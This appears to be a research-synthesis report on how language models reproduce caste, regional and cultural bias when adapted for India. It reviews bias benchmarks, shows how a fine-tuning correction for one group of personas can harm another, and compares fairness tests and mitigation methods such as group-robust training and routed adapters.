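A base model links groups with jobs and abilities before anyone adapts it. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* (2026) describes an audit of Grok, Gemini and Claude. When asked to name the most intelligent engineer in an office, all three gave upper-caste surnames such as Sharma. Grok gave the name Ramesh Valmiki to a person doing manual scavenging, the outlawed but persistent work of clearing human waste by hand. Valmiki is a surname of communities historically forced into this work. The audit gives examples but no counts.

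In *FairI Tales*, Nawale, Khan and colleagues (2025) tested 14 general-purpose models for bias involving 85 Indian castes, religions, regions and tribes. In one task, the models chose the more plausible of two scenarios that differed only in the group named. When the scenarios were about crime, the models chose the version with a Dalit nearly 70% of the time and the version with a Brahmin less than 35%. With religion, however, the models in a related task tended to give the bad roles to members of larger religions and the good ones to members of smaller groups, such as Jains and Buddhists. None of the 14 models had been adapted for India, but Indian developers build on models like these.

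Fine-tuning on festivals and recipes does not directly train a model to drop such associations. In *Fluent but Foreign*, Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues (2025) tested Sarvam-M, an Indian adaptation of the French model Mistral 3.1, as a writing assistant. When one participant chose India's Independence Day as a favourite festival, the model suggested a barbecue, which is how Americans celebrate theirs. The association probably survived from the original training.

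Prejudice can also come from sources that a curator has good reason to trust. The World Values Survey is carefully conducted, but it recorded the opinion that men make better political leaders than women, and CultureLLM turned that opinion into the correct answer for Arabic culture. Histories carry the same risk. *AMBEDKAR* (2025), a paper on reducing caste bias during text generation, includes a test sentence that attributes the position of India's nobility to its "physical power". The model fills in the name of the caste, the Kshatriyas. An expert might approve that sentence as history, although it presents an inherited rank as the result of natural strength.

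Experts who correct AI drafts can fix only what they notice. In the caste audit, Gemini removed the word "Dalit" while polishing an email from "Rohan Kamble, a Dalit researcher". The new version reads well, and a reviewer who never sees the original can't tell that anything is missing. Other patterns become visible only across many drafts. Gemini described a successful entrepreneur called Sunita Kamble as a Dalit founder whose packaging company created opportunities for marginalised women. When the surname was Sharma, it described the founder of a venture-backed health-technology company. A reviewer would probably approve both stories because they are flattering, but hundreds of similar pairs would teach a model to associate upper-caste people with building technology and Dalits with helping their communities.

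Models used as judges can favour answers that resemble their training data. *AlignCultura* (Kashyap, Dras and Naseem, 2026) introduces CulturaX, a set of 1,500 English prompts and answers about culture, unrelated to the web-text collection of the same name. GPT-4.1 wrote the answers, and a Llama model with 8 billion weights kept those it judged helpful, harmless and honest. It accepted answers to 387 of 391 prompts about festivals, but to only 2 of 23 about libraries and 1 of 27 about opera. Poor prompts may explain part of the difference. Either way, the finished set covers the most familiar parts of culture far better than the rest.

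A larger model used as a judge can still be prejudiced. Nawale and colleagues used Llama 3.3, with 70 billion weights, to grade long answers. In their tests, it was among the models that most often linked groups with stereotypes, with rates as high as 79%. Its grades agreed with people's more than 90% of the time, but agreement on a sample can hide errors about particular groups.

Kashyap and colleagues also used their set to compare models, and report that culturally fine-tuned models had 18% fewer cultural failures and scored 4% to 6% higher on helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty combined. The culturally tuned systems were CultureLLM and CulturePark, which uses simulated conversations between people from different cultures. The researchers compared them with general-purpose alignment methods and two openly available models, not with the same models before cultural training, so the 18%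 may partly reflect other differences between the systems. Automated graders did the scoring, so the figure is weak evidence that people from those cultures would find fewer faults.

### Why an American bias test can miss caste

BBQ's categories are American and leave out caste. Mihalcea and colleagues point out that two older, widely used tests, which measure how closely a model associates groups with pleasant or unpleasant words, also rely on Western norms.

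In *BharatBBQ*, Tomar, Sahoo and Bhattacharyya (2025) adapted BBQ for India. They began by asking people, through an anonymous online form, to describe stereotypes they had observed in their communities. From the 241 responses, they kept the stereotypes that at least three people mentioned, and added others from earlier research. They dropped any that they couldn't find in a credible news or research article, which left 307.

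They then went through BBQ's templates, which are short stories with blanks for the people involved.

| Change | Templates | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 16 | A story about the stereotype that Jewish people are greedy, which is rare in India |
| Adapted | 20 | A story about a bombing, with Pakistani replacing nationalities such as Iraqi and Saudi |
| Kept | 164 | Most stories about gender and disability |
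| Newly written | 139 | A story about the stereotype that Baniyas, a trading caste, are business-minded |

The new templates include 25 about caste and 41 about region. Some questions name the group, while others use surnames that suggest it. Two people who knew Indian society reviewed every new template. A program translated the questions into seven Indian languages and back into English, and human annotators corrected translations that had changed the meaning.

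Requiring a published article makes the list easier to defend, but it excludes prejudices that people act on and nobody writes about. A national test can also miss local categories. *AmchiBias* (2026) covers groups in the Indian state of Goa, using pairs of sentences that differ only in the group named. A score of 50% means that a model shows no overall preference for the stereotyped sentence. On caste, five models scored between 53.5% and 67.3% in English, but three of them scored between 43.6% and 51.5% in Konkani, the local language. The models may not know the caste names that Konkani speakers use, such as *Bamon* for Brahmin, so these scores don't show that the models are fairer in Konkani.

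Scoring can also hide prejudice. When a story doesn't contain the answer, Tomar and colleagues calculate

bias score = (times the model chose the stereotyped group − times it chose the other group) ÷ number of questions

Each story comes with two opposite questions, such as who is good at something and who struggles with it. A completely prejudiced model names the stereotyped group for one question and the other group for its opposite. The two choices cancel out, and the score is 0. Tomar and colleagues therefore added a second score:

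stereotype score = answers that fit the stereotype ÷ number of questions

The prejudiced model now scores 1, and a model that always answers "unknown" scores 0. But a model that guesses at random among the three options scores 0.33, so a weak model can look prejudiced. Either score can mislead unless it is read alongside the model's accuracy.

### Does regional training reduce local bias?

Tomar and colleagues tested five models, including a small one from the Indian company Sarvam. On the original BBQ, the Sarvam model's bias scores for stories without an answer ranged from 0 to 0.04. The table gives scores for the two new Indian categories, with the questions in English and no examples in the prompt.

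| Model | Caste | Region |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | −0.08 | 0.23 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| Phi 3.5 | −0.01 | 0.20 |
| BLOOMZ | −0.02 | 0.08 |
| Sarvam | 0.14 | 0.24 |

An Indian developer who relied on the American test, BBQ, would have missed the highest score in both columns. Tomar and colleagues suggest that BBQ may have been in Sarvam's training data. Because Sarvam's accuracy was low, its near-zero scores could also come from answers that cancelled each other out.

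In Tomar and colleagues' published scores for stories without an answer, bias was higher on the Indian test than on BBQ in only 12 of 40 comparisons across the eight categories that the tests share. For these stories, the scores don't support their conclusion that bias is generally higher on the Indian test. The test is useful mainly because it covers prejudices that BBQ leaves out.

These results can't show whether training on Indian data caused Sarvam's caste score, because Tomar and colleagues didn't test a version of the model from before that training. Agarwal and colleagues tested six Indian and six general-purpose models and compared Indian models with their base models, but they measured values and customs, not stereotypes. The next table shows accuracy on CulturalBench's multiple-choice questions for four Indian models and their base models.

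| Base model and Indian adaptation | Questions about India | Questions about the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 → Gajendra | 57% → 45% | 69% → 59% |
| Llama 2 → Airavata | 57% → 52% | 69% → 70% |
| Gemma → Aryabhatta | 50% → 53% | 82% → 74% |
| Mistral 3.1 → Sarvam-M | 81% → 79% | 92% → 87% |

There were only 46 questions about India, so Aryabhatta's gain and Sarvam-M's loss each amount to about one question. The etiquette results are more worrying, because Sarvam-M judged 35% of NormAd's Indian stories correctly when the prompt gave only the country, compared with 61% for Mistral. When the prompt didn't mention India, all six Indian models were farther from the average Indian on the cultural map than the average American was. Agarwal and colleagues suspect the cause is the training data, much of which developers translated from English.

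They also had 115 Indian participants write short texts, most of them with suggestions from a model. When the topic was a favourite food or public figure, 92% of Sarvam-M's first suggestions were not Indian. Telling the model that the user was Indian made all the first suggestions Indian. However, the descriptions still included phrases like "spices that tell a story", which few people would use about their own dinner and which present India as a tourist might see it.

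Researchers could next run BharatBBQ on both Sarvam-M and Mistral 3.1 to see whether this adaptation reduced or increased caste bias. *EsBBQ and CaBBQ* (2025), which adapts BBQ to Spanish and Catalan, similarly compares models with and without instruction training.

### Describing a norm, endorsing it and applying it

Suppose a developer trains a model on the marriage customs of a district where most families insist on marrying within their caste. Even if the developer disapproves of that rule, someone there who plans to marry across caste needs to know how relatives might react, and a model that avoids the subject leaves them unprepared. Outsiders have also long judged which customs are backward, and a developer who removes everything offensive may be replacing local values with their own. When Gemini edited an email to sound neutral, for example, it removed an identity that the writer had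 chosen to state.

Removing uncomfortable opinions can misinform people too. In a survey that Agarwal and colleagues used, 53% of Indian respondents said that military rule would be a somewhat good or very good way to govern the country. The model Sarvam-M gave the answer "very bad" a probability of 98%. Many people will prefer the model's answer, but it poorly reflects Indian opinion.

The account of a culture that reaches a dataset often comes from people with power. Dalits are as Indian as Brahmins, and a daughter belongs to her culture as much as her father does. A model that repeats a hierarchy as local custom gives it new authority, and can do this in millions of conversations while people within the culture are trying to change it. A developer who removes caste prejudice from a model can be following Indian values. B. R. Ambedkar, a Dalit, chaired the committee that drafted India's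 constitution, which abolished untouchability in 1950.

The second argument is stronger when members of the lower-ranked group object to the norm, as many Dalits do. The developer then has to choose between local views, and calling one of them "the culture" is still a choice. The model should still know that the norm exists, so the first argument is correct on that point.

Developers can resolve much of the conflict between including local knowledge and keeping out local prejudice by separating describing a norm from endorsing or applying it. A model describes a norm when it reports that many families in a district refuse marriages between castes, endorses it when it calls such marriages wrong, and applies it when it infers a user's caste from a surname and suggests partners or jobs to match. Useful local knowledge requires only description, while endorsing and applying the norm cause most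 of the harm.

Suppose the student who wants to leave a degree is a woman. The model could mention that some relatives may press her to marry if she leaves, and it could help her plan for that. But it would be applying the norm if it assumed that she needed the degree less than a brother would.

Training methods and tests often blur these differences. CultureRL's reward for majority opinions, for instance, trains a model to endorse them. One of AMBEDKAR's examples of models reproducing caste stereotypes is an incomplete sentence saying that upper-caste people fear that a member of some group riding a horse in a wedding procession would undermine their dominance. Completing it with "Dalit" describes a real prejudice without approving of it. A model trained to avoid that answer might become less able to explain the danger a Dalit groom could face.

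Curators can word examples to reduce the confusion between describing a custom and prescribing it. They can write "Many families here expect a wife to live with her husband's parents", which people can check, instead of "A wife should live with her husband's parents", which trains the model to give an instruction.

### Recognising a stereotype and producing one

Developers often try to reduce prejudice by training a model to spot it. *IndRegBias* (2026) provides 25,000 social media comments that experts labelled for prejudice about Indian regions, and fine-tuning on them substantially improved detection. *IndiCASA* (2025) trained a model to separate stereotyped sentences from ones that contradict the stereotype. This worked better for caste than for religion. Such detectors can help filter training data or flag bad answers.

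Detecting stereotypes and writing without them depend on different probabilities. A detector learns to give the label "stereotype" a high probability after reading "The sewage cleaner is a Dalit". A chatbot produces the stereotype if it gives "Dalit" a high probability after "The sewage cleaner is a". Training can raise the first probability without changing the second. A good detector even has to learn the association between Dalits and sewage cleaning to recognise the stereotype.

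Kazi (2024), in *Addressing Stereotypes in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned older models, including GPT-3.5, on two collections of stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences. Scores on tests of the same kind improved by up to 20%, but the models often relied on keywords. In these tests, a model chooses among ready-made answers, which reveals little about the stories or advice it would write. Kazi also cites earlier work in which GPT-4 tended to avoid stereotypes on standard tests but still showed them when matching words with groups.

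Prejudice can also be more visible in decisions than in stated opinions. *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making* (2026) tested six models on eight traits. Judgements varied noticeably by region in 26 of the 48 combinations of model and trait, most of all for ambition. Regional differences were even more widespread when the models made decisions about education, work and social life. A model that has learned to answer carefully when asked whether a region's people are ambitious may still favour job applicants from some regions over others.

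Developers can easily confuse detecting stereotypes with preventing them. The CALM system scored 85.3 out of 100 at detecting stereotypes in sentences that other people or models wrote. The paper presents this as evidence that CALM reduces bias, but the score doesn't show that CALM's own answers contain fewer stereotypes.

The paper also reports how often stereotypes appeared in twelve other models' answers to 1,000 culturally neutral prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest share of answers containing stereotypes, at 36.9%, followed by GPT-4o at 38.6% and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 43.2%. Llama 3 with 70 billion weights reached 57.6%. Across the models, the share was 79.7% for answers about professions and 14.1% for answers about LGBTQ+ people.

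CALM's own classifier did all the labelling. In a check on separate test sentences, it scored 98.3 for LGBTQ+ stereotypes but only 74.9 for professions, so the highest reported share comes from one of the categories it labels least reliably. Errors like these can change a count considerably:

reported share = share of stereotypes caught × true share + false alarm rate × (1 − true share)

If 20% of answers contain a stereotype, and a classifier catches 75% of those but also flags 25% of the harmless answers, it flags 0.75 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.80, or 35%, of all answers. CALM's counts justify a closer look at answers about professions, but they don't establish how common the stereotypes are.

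### Countermeasures and their evidence

A curator can test for bias by writing a request, copying it with only the group or surname changed, and checking that the answers are equally good. The same pairs can serve as training data. When Nawale and colleagues tested models with such requests, the models gave some groups more detailed and sympathetic advice than others. According to Kazi's review of earlier research, training older models on sentences with the groups swapped worked especially well against gender bias.

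Only the group should change within a pair. The two entrepreneurs in Gemini's stories had different first names as well as surnames, so the contrast can't be attributed to caste alone. Answers can be equally good without being identical. If a manager insults an employee for being Dalit, the answer should mention India's law against caste atrocities, which would be irrelevant to a Brahmin with a rude manager.

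Training data can include counter-stereotypical examples, such as a Dalit professor or a male nurse, to weaken the usual associations. The story of Sunita Kamble shows a weakness of this approach. A successful Dalit founder contradicts the old stereotype about menial work, but a model that always gives her company a social mission has learned a new stereotype. The data also need Dalit characters whose caste plays no part in the story. Too many counter-stereotypical examples can bias a model in the opposite direction. Several models had negative scores for religion on BharatBBQ, meaning that they chose the non-stereotyped group more often, and Tomar and colleagues suggest overcorrection as one possible reason.

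Members of a group described in the data can recognise insults, surnames and local terms that other experts miss. For Nawale and colleagues' test, 22 annotators from different regions and communities listed stereotypes from their own experience. Five sociologists then removed neutral facts, such as that Sikhs wear turbans. This improved the test, but nobody trained a model on the material, so the project can't show that such review makes a model fairer. Reviewers also disagree, and the IndRegBias team notes that an annotator's background can strongly influence whether a comment seems mildly or moderately biased. One Dalit reviewer therefore can't approve a dataset for all Dalits.

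Collective Constitutional AI, an experiment by Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, offers more direct evidence of how training affects bias. In 2023 about 1,000 American adults proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals. The organisers turned the proposals with broad support into principles, and Anthropic trained a model to follow them. Compared with a model trained on principles written by Anthropic's staff, this model showed less bias in all nine categories of the BBQ bias benchmark and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics.

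The participants and the bias test were both American, so the result can't show that the method would reduce caste prejudice. The voting rule could even prevent that. The organisers favoured statements that different opinion groups agreed on, which keeps one faction from dictating the rules but also lets a dominant group block a principle it dislikes. In an Indian version, a rule against guessing caste from surnames might fail for lack of upper-caste support. Organisers could let Dalits and other low-ranked groups draft some of the principles. They could also publish the proposals that the wider vote rejected.

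## How a correction for one group can harm another

If a model represents a group badly, a developer can train it further on that group's answers. But the model uses the same weights for everyone, so the correction may also change its answers for other groups. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) corrected two models this way and measured the effect on every other group in their data.

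### One question and 63 personas

The study tests models on one question from the World Values Survey, "How important is God in your life?", with answers from 1 (not at all important) to 10 (very important). The average answer was 2.8 in China, where 52% of people chose 1, and 6.7 in the United States, where 39% chose 10. Slovakia's average was 6.4.

Czolgowski and Iyasele combined these three countries with two sexes, four age groups and three levels of education to make 72 personas. They dropped nine that matched fewer than 10 survey respondents, which left 23 Chinese, 23 Slovak and 17 American personas. Each model answered as each persona 100 times, at a temperature of 0.7 so that its answers could vary.

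The three models were Bielik-11B, from the Polish open-source group SpeakLeash; Qwen3-4B, from the Chinese company Alibaba; and the 12-billion-weight Gemma 3, from Google. Poland is missing from the survey's seventh wave, so the study used Slovakia instead.

To compare a model's 100 answers with those of real respondents, the study used the normalised Wasserstein distance. This is the smallest average number of steps that the model's answers would have to move along the scale to match people's answers, divided by the largest possible number:

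distance = [|F(1) − G(1)| + |F(2) − G(2)| + … + |F(9) − G(9)|] ÷ 9

F(k) is the share of people who answered k or lower, and G(k) is the share of the model's answers that are k or lower. Suppose half of a group answers 8, the other half answers 10, and the model always answers 7. To match the group, half of the model's answers have to move one step and half three, an average of two steps, so the distance is 2 ÷ 9, or 0.22. F(k) and G(k) differ by 1 at k = 7 and by 0.5 at both k = 8 and k = 9, which also adds up to 2.

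Some groups are easier to match than others. If everyone in a group answers 1, a model can reach a distance of 0 by always answering 1. If half the group answers 1 and half answers 10, a model that repeats any single number has a distance of 0.5. The table shows the average distances before fine-tuning.

| Model | China | Slovakia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik-11B | 0.173 | 0.249 | 0.288 |
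| Gemma 3 | 0.199 | 0.306 | 0.293 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.436 | 0.286 | 0.348 |

No model did best on the country most closely associated with it, and Qwen did worst on China. Bielik's low score for China is less impressive than it looks, because a model that always answered 1 would be only about 0.20 from the Chinese national answers, which average 1.8 steps above 1. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) reports that models tend to fit a country better when its answers are close to the average human answer, which is another reason for caution when comparing countries.

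### Correcting Bielik for five American personas

For each model, Czolgowski and Iyasele chose the five personas they could most confidently call badly matched. They ranked personas by the lower end of a 95% confidence interval, so that a persona with few respondents wouldn't make the list by chance. Bielik's five were four groups of American men and one of American women, all with medium or higher education.

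The training data were these groups' most common answers to 236 other survey questions, or 1,180 examples. The questions covered subjects such as politics, economics and family values, but none were about religion. Training a rank-16 LoRA adapter on these examples took less than 14 minutes on one graphics processor. The table shows how the distances changed on the question about God.

| Personas | Average change in distance | Average percentage change | Improved | Worsened |
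|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 American targets | −0.058 | −16.8% | 5 | 0 |
| 12 other American | +0.008 | +6.3% | 6 | 6 |
| 23 Slovak | −0.032 | −10.4% | 20 | 3 |
| 23 Chinese | +0.077 | +50.2% | 3 | 20 |

The correction worked for its targets, and memorised answers can't explain the improvement because the training data excluded religion. But results for Chinese personas worsened by 50.2% on average, more than the targets improved. That figure averages each persona's own percentage change, which gives great weight to personas that started with small distances. The average Chinese distance rose by about 45%, from 0.173 to 0.250.

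Older Chinese people fared worst. For Chinese men over 65 with lower education, the distance rose by 251%, to 0.439. Bielik's five worst-matched personas were all American before the correction and all Chinese after it, and four of those Chinese personas were over 65.

An overall average hides this harm. Gains for the Slovak personas offset much of the loss for the Chinese personas, so the average distance across the 58 personas outside the target group rose by only 0.019, which was not statistically significant. A developer who checked only this average could easily conclude that the correction had no side effects.

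Czolgowski and Iyasele attribute the pattern to a general shift towards higher answers. The shift helped Slovak personas because Slovak answers are similar to American ones, but it moved the model away from China's low answers. They also report that harm increased with a persona's cultural distance from the targets (correlation 0.57). But they measured cultural distance by national averages on this one question, so the 58 personas have only three different distance values. The correlation therefore mostly reflects the difference between China and the other two countries.

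Cultural distance may not predict which other groups a correction will harm. *Cross-Cultural Transfer of Commonsense Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) adapted models with examples from one Arab country and tested them on others. Some adaptations lowered accuracy in other countries, but the median correlations between cultural similarity and improvement were weak, ranging from −0.30 to 0.23. Similarly, *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) found that methods for reducing one kind of bias often made another kind worse.

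### Why the same method failed for Qwen

The five personas that Qwen matched worst were all Chinese men, and Qwen was trained on 1,003 of the most common answers from their groups. Four of the five got worse, by 13.5% to 24.0%, and the fifth hardly changed. Sixteen of the 18 other Chinese personas also got worse, and the average decline across all 18 was 27.6%. Of the 17 American personas, 15 improved.

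Czolgowski and Iyasele suggest that Qwen's earlier preference training is the cause. Human raters may have considered moderately religious answers safer than dismissive ones, which would have trained the model to avoid low numbers and made it harder to correct. This is a conjecture, because the study didn't test a version of Qwen from before preference training.

Evidence from other experiments is mixed. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, including one with 4 billion weights, and tracked their positions on topics such as immigration and abortion. Supervised fine-tuning largely set these positions. Ordinary preference training usually changed them little, because the better and worse answers in standard datasets tend to express similar values, but preference data with deliberately contrasting values did change them. The conjecture therefore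 holds only if Alibaba's data favoured religious answers fairly consistently, which nobody has shown.

It is also unclear whether an existing preference would resist correction. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, gave 11 copies of a Llama model different leanings toward the majority answers of American Democrats or Republicans. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced mixture removed the leaning from all 11. The Llama models' training data covered the test questions in different words, but Qwen's contained nothing about religion, so Qwen may simply have lacked relevant examples.

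The study mentions model size as another possible cause, since Qwen has less than half as many weights as Bielik. But Qwen also had fewer examples, a larger initial error and a different target country, so the experiment can't separate these causes.

Both models may also have picked up a tendency from the format, such as choosing higher numbers on long scales. In the published example for each model, training moved the answers up the scale, even though one model learned from Americans and the other from Chinese people. Training another adapter on randomly chosen personas would help test this explanation, but the study has no such control.

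These doubts limit what can be concluded about culture from the results, which come from one question, three countries and one prompt template. Slovakia is also an imperfect substitute for Poland, and training on each group's most common answer teaches a model nothing about disagreement within the group. The results do establish that an adapter can help the groups it targets and harm others, yet show no significant average side effect. The study didn't test advice, so it doesn't show that older Chinese users would get worse advice from Bielik.

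### Four tests of fairness

Whether Bielik became fairer depends on what a developer compares. After training, the average distances were about 0.250 for China, 0.217 for Slovakia and 0.277 for the United States, calculated by adding the published changes to the starting averages. The table uses these calculated values and the published scores for individual personas.

| Test | Before | After | Result |
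|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance over all 63 personas | 0.232 | 0.245 | Worse |
| Gap between the best- and worst-served countries | 0.115 | 0.060 | Better |
| Distance for the worst identified persona | 0.365 | 0.439 | Worse |
| No group may become worse off | – | China: 0.173 → 0.250 | Fails |

The average rises because the losses for Chinese personas outweigh all the gains for other groups. If those groups had gained enough to compensate, the average would not have risen, even with the same harm to Chinese personas.

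The gap shrinks mainly because results got worse for China, the best-served country. If China had stayed at 0.173, the gap would have fallen only to about 0.104. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down, where a system appears fairer because some people get worse results, even though their loss wasn't needed to help anyone else. In cancer screening, for example, a developer could equalise detection rates by missing more cancers in the group that the system had served best.

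Whether the result for the worst-served group improves depends on how the developer defines a group. It improved when groups were defined by country, with the American average falling from 0.288 to 0.277, but worsened when they were defined by persona, because the harm fell heavily on older Chinese people.

The rule against harm compares each group with its own starting point. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) states it as a condition on every group's error. In terms of distance, it is

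D_g(adapted model) ≤ D_g(base model), for every group g

This rule protects Chinese users, but it can also preserve an unfair starting position, because a tiny loss for a well-served group would block a large gain for a badly served one. A developer also has to allow for random variation, because 100 sampled answers will rarely give exactly the same distance twice.

Even after the loss, Chinese personas were still closer to their survey answers than American personas were. This could partly justify the correction if the distances meant the same thing in both countries. But China's answers are easier to match, so equal distances don't imply that the model serves both groups equally well.

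Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum standard for every group instead of equalising results. Suppose the standard were a distance of no more than 0.30. All five American targets failed it before the correction and passed afterwards, at 0.276 to 0.290. But five Chinese personas failed it after the correction, at 0.308 to 0.439.

Qwen failed all four tests. By the same calculation, its average distance rose from about 0.357 to 0.375 and its gap between countries from 0.150 to about 0.235. The figure for its worst identified persona rose from 0.637 to 0.723. The choice of test matters most when a correction helps some groups and harms others, so developers should choose the test before they see the results.

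### Penalising harm to other groups

Czolgowski and Iyasele propose adding a penalty to the training loss for harm to personas outside the target group, but they did not test it. A simple version discourages the model from drifting away from the base model when it answers as other groups:

L = L_target + λ × average over other groups of KL(p₀, p)

L_target is the ordinary training loss on the target group's examples. The KL term uses the same formula as training on survey proportions, but compares the fine-tuned model's answer probabilities, p, with the base model's, p₀. If the two agree, the penalty is 0. A larger λ puts more weight on preserving the base model's answers and less on helping the target group.

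This version preserves the base model's mistakes along with its good answers. In Bielik's case, it would have discouraged the improvement for Slovak personas as well as the harm to Chinese ones. If the developer has survey answers for the other groups, the penalty can apply only to losses:

L = L_target + λ × average over other groups of max(0, D_g − D_g⁰)

D_g is group g's current distance and D_g⁰ is its distance in the base model. For Bielik, the average changes were +0.077 for Chinese personas, −0.032 for Slovak ones and +0.008 for the other Americans. Counting only the losses gives a penalty of (0.077 + 0 + 0.008) ÷ 3, or 0.028, before multiplying by λ. A plain average of the changes would be 0.018, because the Slovak gains would cancel part of the Chinese loss. The penalty uses country averages, so it could still miss harm to a smaller group, such as older men.

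A developer could also mix the other groups' answers into the training data, but Liu and colleagues varied the shares of two groups' majority answers and found that training exaggerated the imbalance. If 70% of the examples followed one group, the model typically gave that group's answer more than 70% of the time on questions covered in training. Asking the model to reason before answering reduced this effect.

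### Training on the worst-served group's loss

Another approach directs training towards whichever group currently has the highest loss:

L = max over groups of L_g

In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) do this gradually by giving each group a weight and raising it when the group's loss is high:

new weight of g = old weight × exp(η × L_g) ÷ sum of the same quantity over all groups

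The number η sets how quickly the weights change. Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.9 and 0.4. With η at 1, their new weights are 0.62 and 0.38, so the first group's loss counts for more in the next update. The full method also corrects for differences in the amount of data per group.

Ramesh and colleagues tested the method on opinion data from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, using a Gemma model with 2 billion weights. Each training pair ranked a country's most popular answer above a randomly chosen alternative. Compared with ordinary preference training, the method lowered the loss for the worst-served country and narrowed the gap between countries, averaged over five runs. These results come directly from cultural data, but the model learned only which answer was most popular.

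The group with the highest loss isn't always the one that training can help most. A deeply divided population will have a high loss even if the model predicts its opinions perfectly, and the method may harm other groups by continuing to give that population weight. A developer can reduce this problem by subtracting the lowest loss each group could reach from that group's actual loss.

Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, use a milder method that keeps every group involved. Each country scores the model's answers from 0 to 1, and the software keeps a running average of its scores, h_g. The weights are

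weight of g = exp((1 − h_g) ÷ 0.1) ÷ sum of the same quantity over all groups

If two countries have running averages of 0.80 and 0.70, their weights are 0.27 and 0.73. Once all the scores are nearly equal, the method returns to a plain average.

On international opinion questions, this method gave three small models a higher average score across countries and a higher lowest country score than either plain averaging or training only on the lowest score. Gemma, for example, averaged 0.861, with a lowest score of 0.843. In a separate comparison of eight countries, including Nigeria, Egypt and India, none fell below its score in the base model. Gemma's scores for these eight rose from roughly 0.68 to about 0.88 to 0.89. These scores were all above the average for the full set, so the eight did not include the lowest-scoring country, but that country's 0.843 was still well above the eight's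 starting scores.

These results are encouraging but narrow. The targets were another model's predictions of each country's opinions, because many countries hadn't answered every question. All the countries also scored the same set of answers, so the model learned a compromise reasonably close to each of them, whereas a cultural adaptation usually has to give different answers to different populations. Every method in the comparison included a penalty for drifting from an earlier version of the model, so the experiment doesn't show how much the penalty helped.

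### Confining an adapter to its intended users

A developer can avoid most side effects by switching the adapter off for everyone else:

W' = W + s × (α/r)BA

Here s is 1 for the intended users and 0 for others. When s is 0, the weights are those of the base model, so the adapter can't change the answer. The published results imply that if Bielik's adapter had been applied only for the five target personas, the average distance would have fallen from 0.232 to 0.227 and the gap between countries from 0.115 to 0.098, without worse results for any other persona.

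This assumes that the system knows which group the user belongs to. The study's personas came with labels, but users often don't. If a router gave the American adapter to 10% of requests from each Chinese persona, the average Chinese distance would rise by up to 0.008, a tenth of the original harm. Users would still experience the full harm whenever they received the wrong adapter. *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts* (2025) combines separate components for each group with the rule against harm, but does not apply them to cultural data.

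Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CuMA*, tested a related design on the World Values Survey. Their system has eight adapters, and a router mixes two of them according to both the text and a description of the user:

output = W₀h + g₁B₁A₁h + … + g₈B₈A₈h

W₀ contains the base model's fixed weights, h is the list of numbers that represents the text at that point in the model, and g₁ to g₈ are the router's weights, six of which are zero. On an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the system's distance from the survey answers was 0.188, compared with 0.270 for a single LoRA adapter and 0.385 for the base model.

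Most of this gain probably did not come from the user's description. When Sun and colleagues removed that description from the router's input, the distance rose only to 0.197. The full system also trained about 11 times as many weights as the single adapter.

Sun and colleagues also report distances for nine cultural regions, ranging from 0.197 for English-speaking countries to 0.281 for Central Asia. All nine are higher than the overall figure of 0.188, so that figure can't be a weighted average of them. It may instead come from pooling everyone's answers, where one region's errors can cancel another's. The main results also don't give the base model's distance for each region, so readers can't tell from them whether any region became worse off.

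Sun and colleagues acknowledge that real users' demographic details may be missing, wrong or private. A service that asks for these details should explain why and let users decline.

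## How to check equity of outcomes for each adaptation

Equity of outcomes means that no group gets an unfair share of an adapted model's benefits or harms. It depends on what happens to users as well as on the model's answers. Developers have to check it again for every adaptation.

### Why an earlier pass doesn't carry over

Fine-tuning can change how a model treats a group even when the training data have nothing to do with that group. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned four popular models on ordinary chatbot conversations and compared 235 of the resulting versions with their base models. On BBQ questions that left out the deciding fact, a quarter of the versions lost at least 13 points of accuracy. Losses were largest for questions about sexual orientation and nationality. Accuracy tended to fall most in the categories where the base models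 had been fairest, perhaps because those scores had the most room to drop.

A model can pass one kind of test and fail another. Llama 3 refused dangerous requests about as reliably after fine-tuning as before, but a quarter of its fine-tuned versions lost 30 points or more on the same BBQ bias questions.

Results in one language may not hold in another. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) trained six small models on the same harmless examples in nine languages. They measured how often each model complied with harmful requests in English and in the language of its training data. After training, some models complied less often in English but more often in the training language. Scores for general ability didn't reveal the problem.

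Success with one culture also does not predict success with the next. Czolgowski and Iyasele's method improved Bielik's results on its American targets but worsened Qwen's on most of its Chinese ones. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) found surprising variation in safety results after seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning setup. Developers therefore need to test the exact version they plan to release.

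### A procedure for each release

Suppose a university in the European Union adapts a chatbot to advise students from Bangladeshi families. The university should first list the intended users and the groups most likely to be served badly. These might include women, religious minorities, students whose parents borrowed to pay the fees, and people who write in Sylheti, a language of north-eastern Bangladesh. The list should also include students from other backgrounds if a router might send them to the adapted model by mistake. Members of each group can tell the developers which errors would hurt them most.

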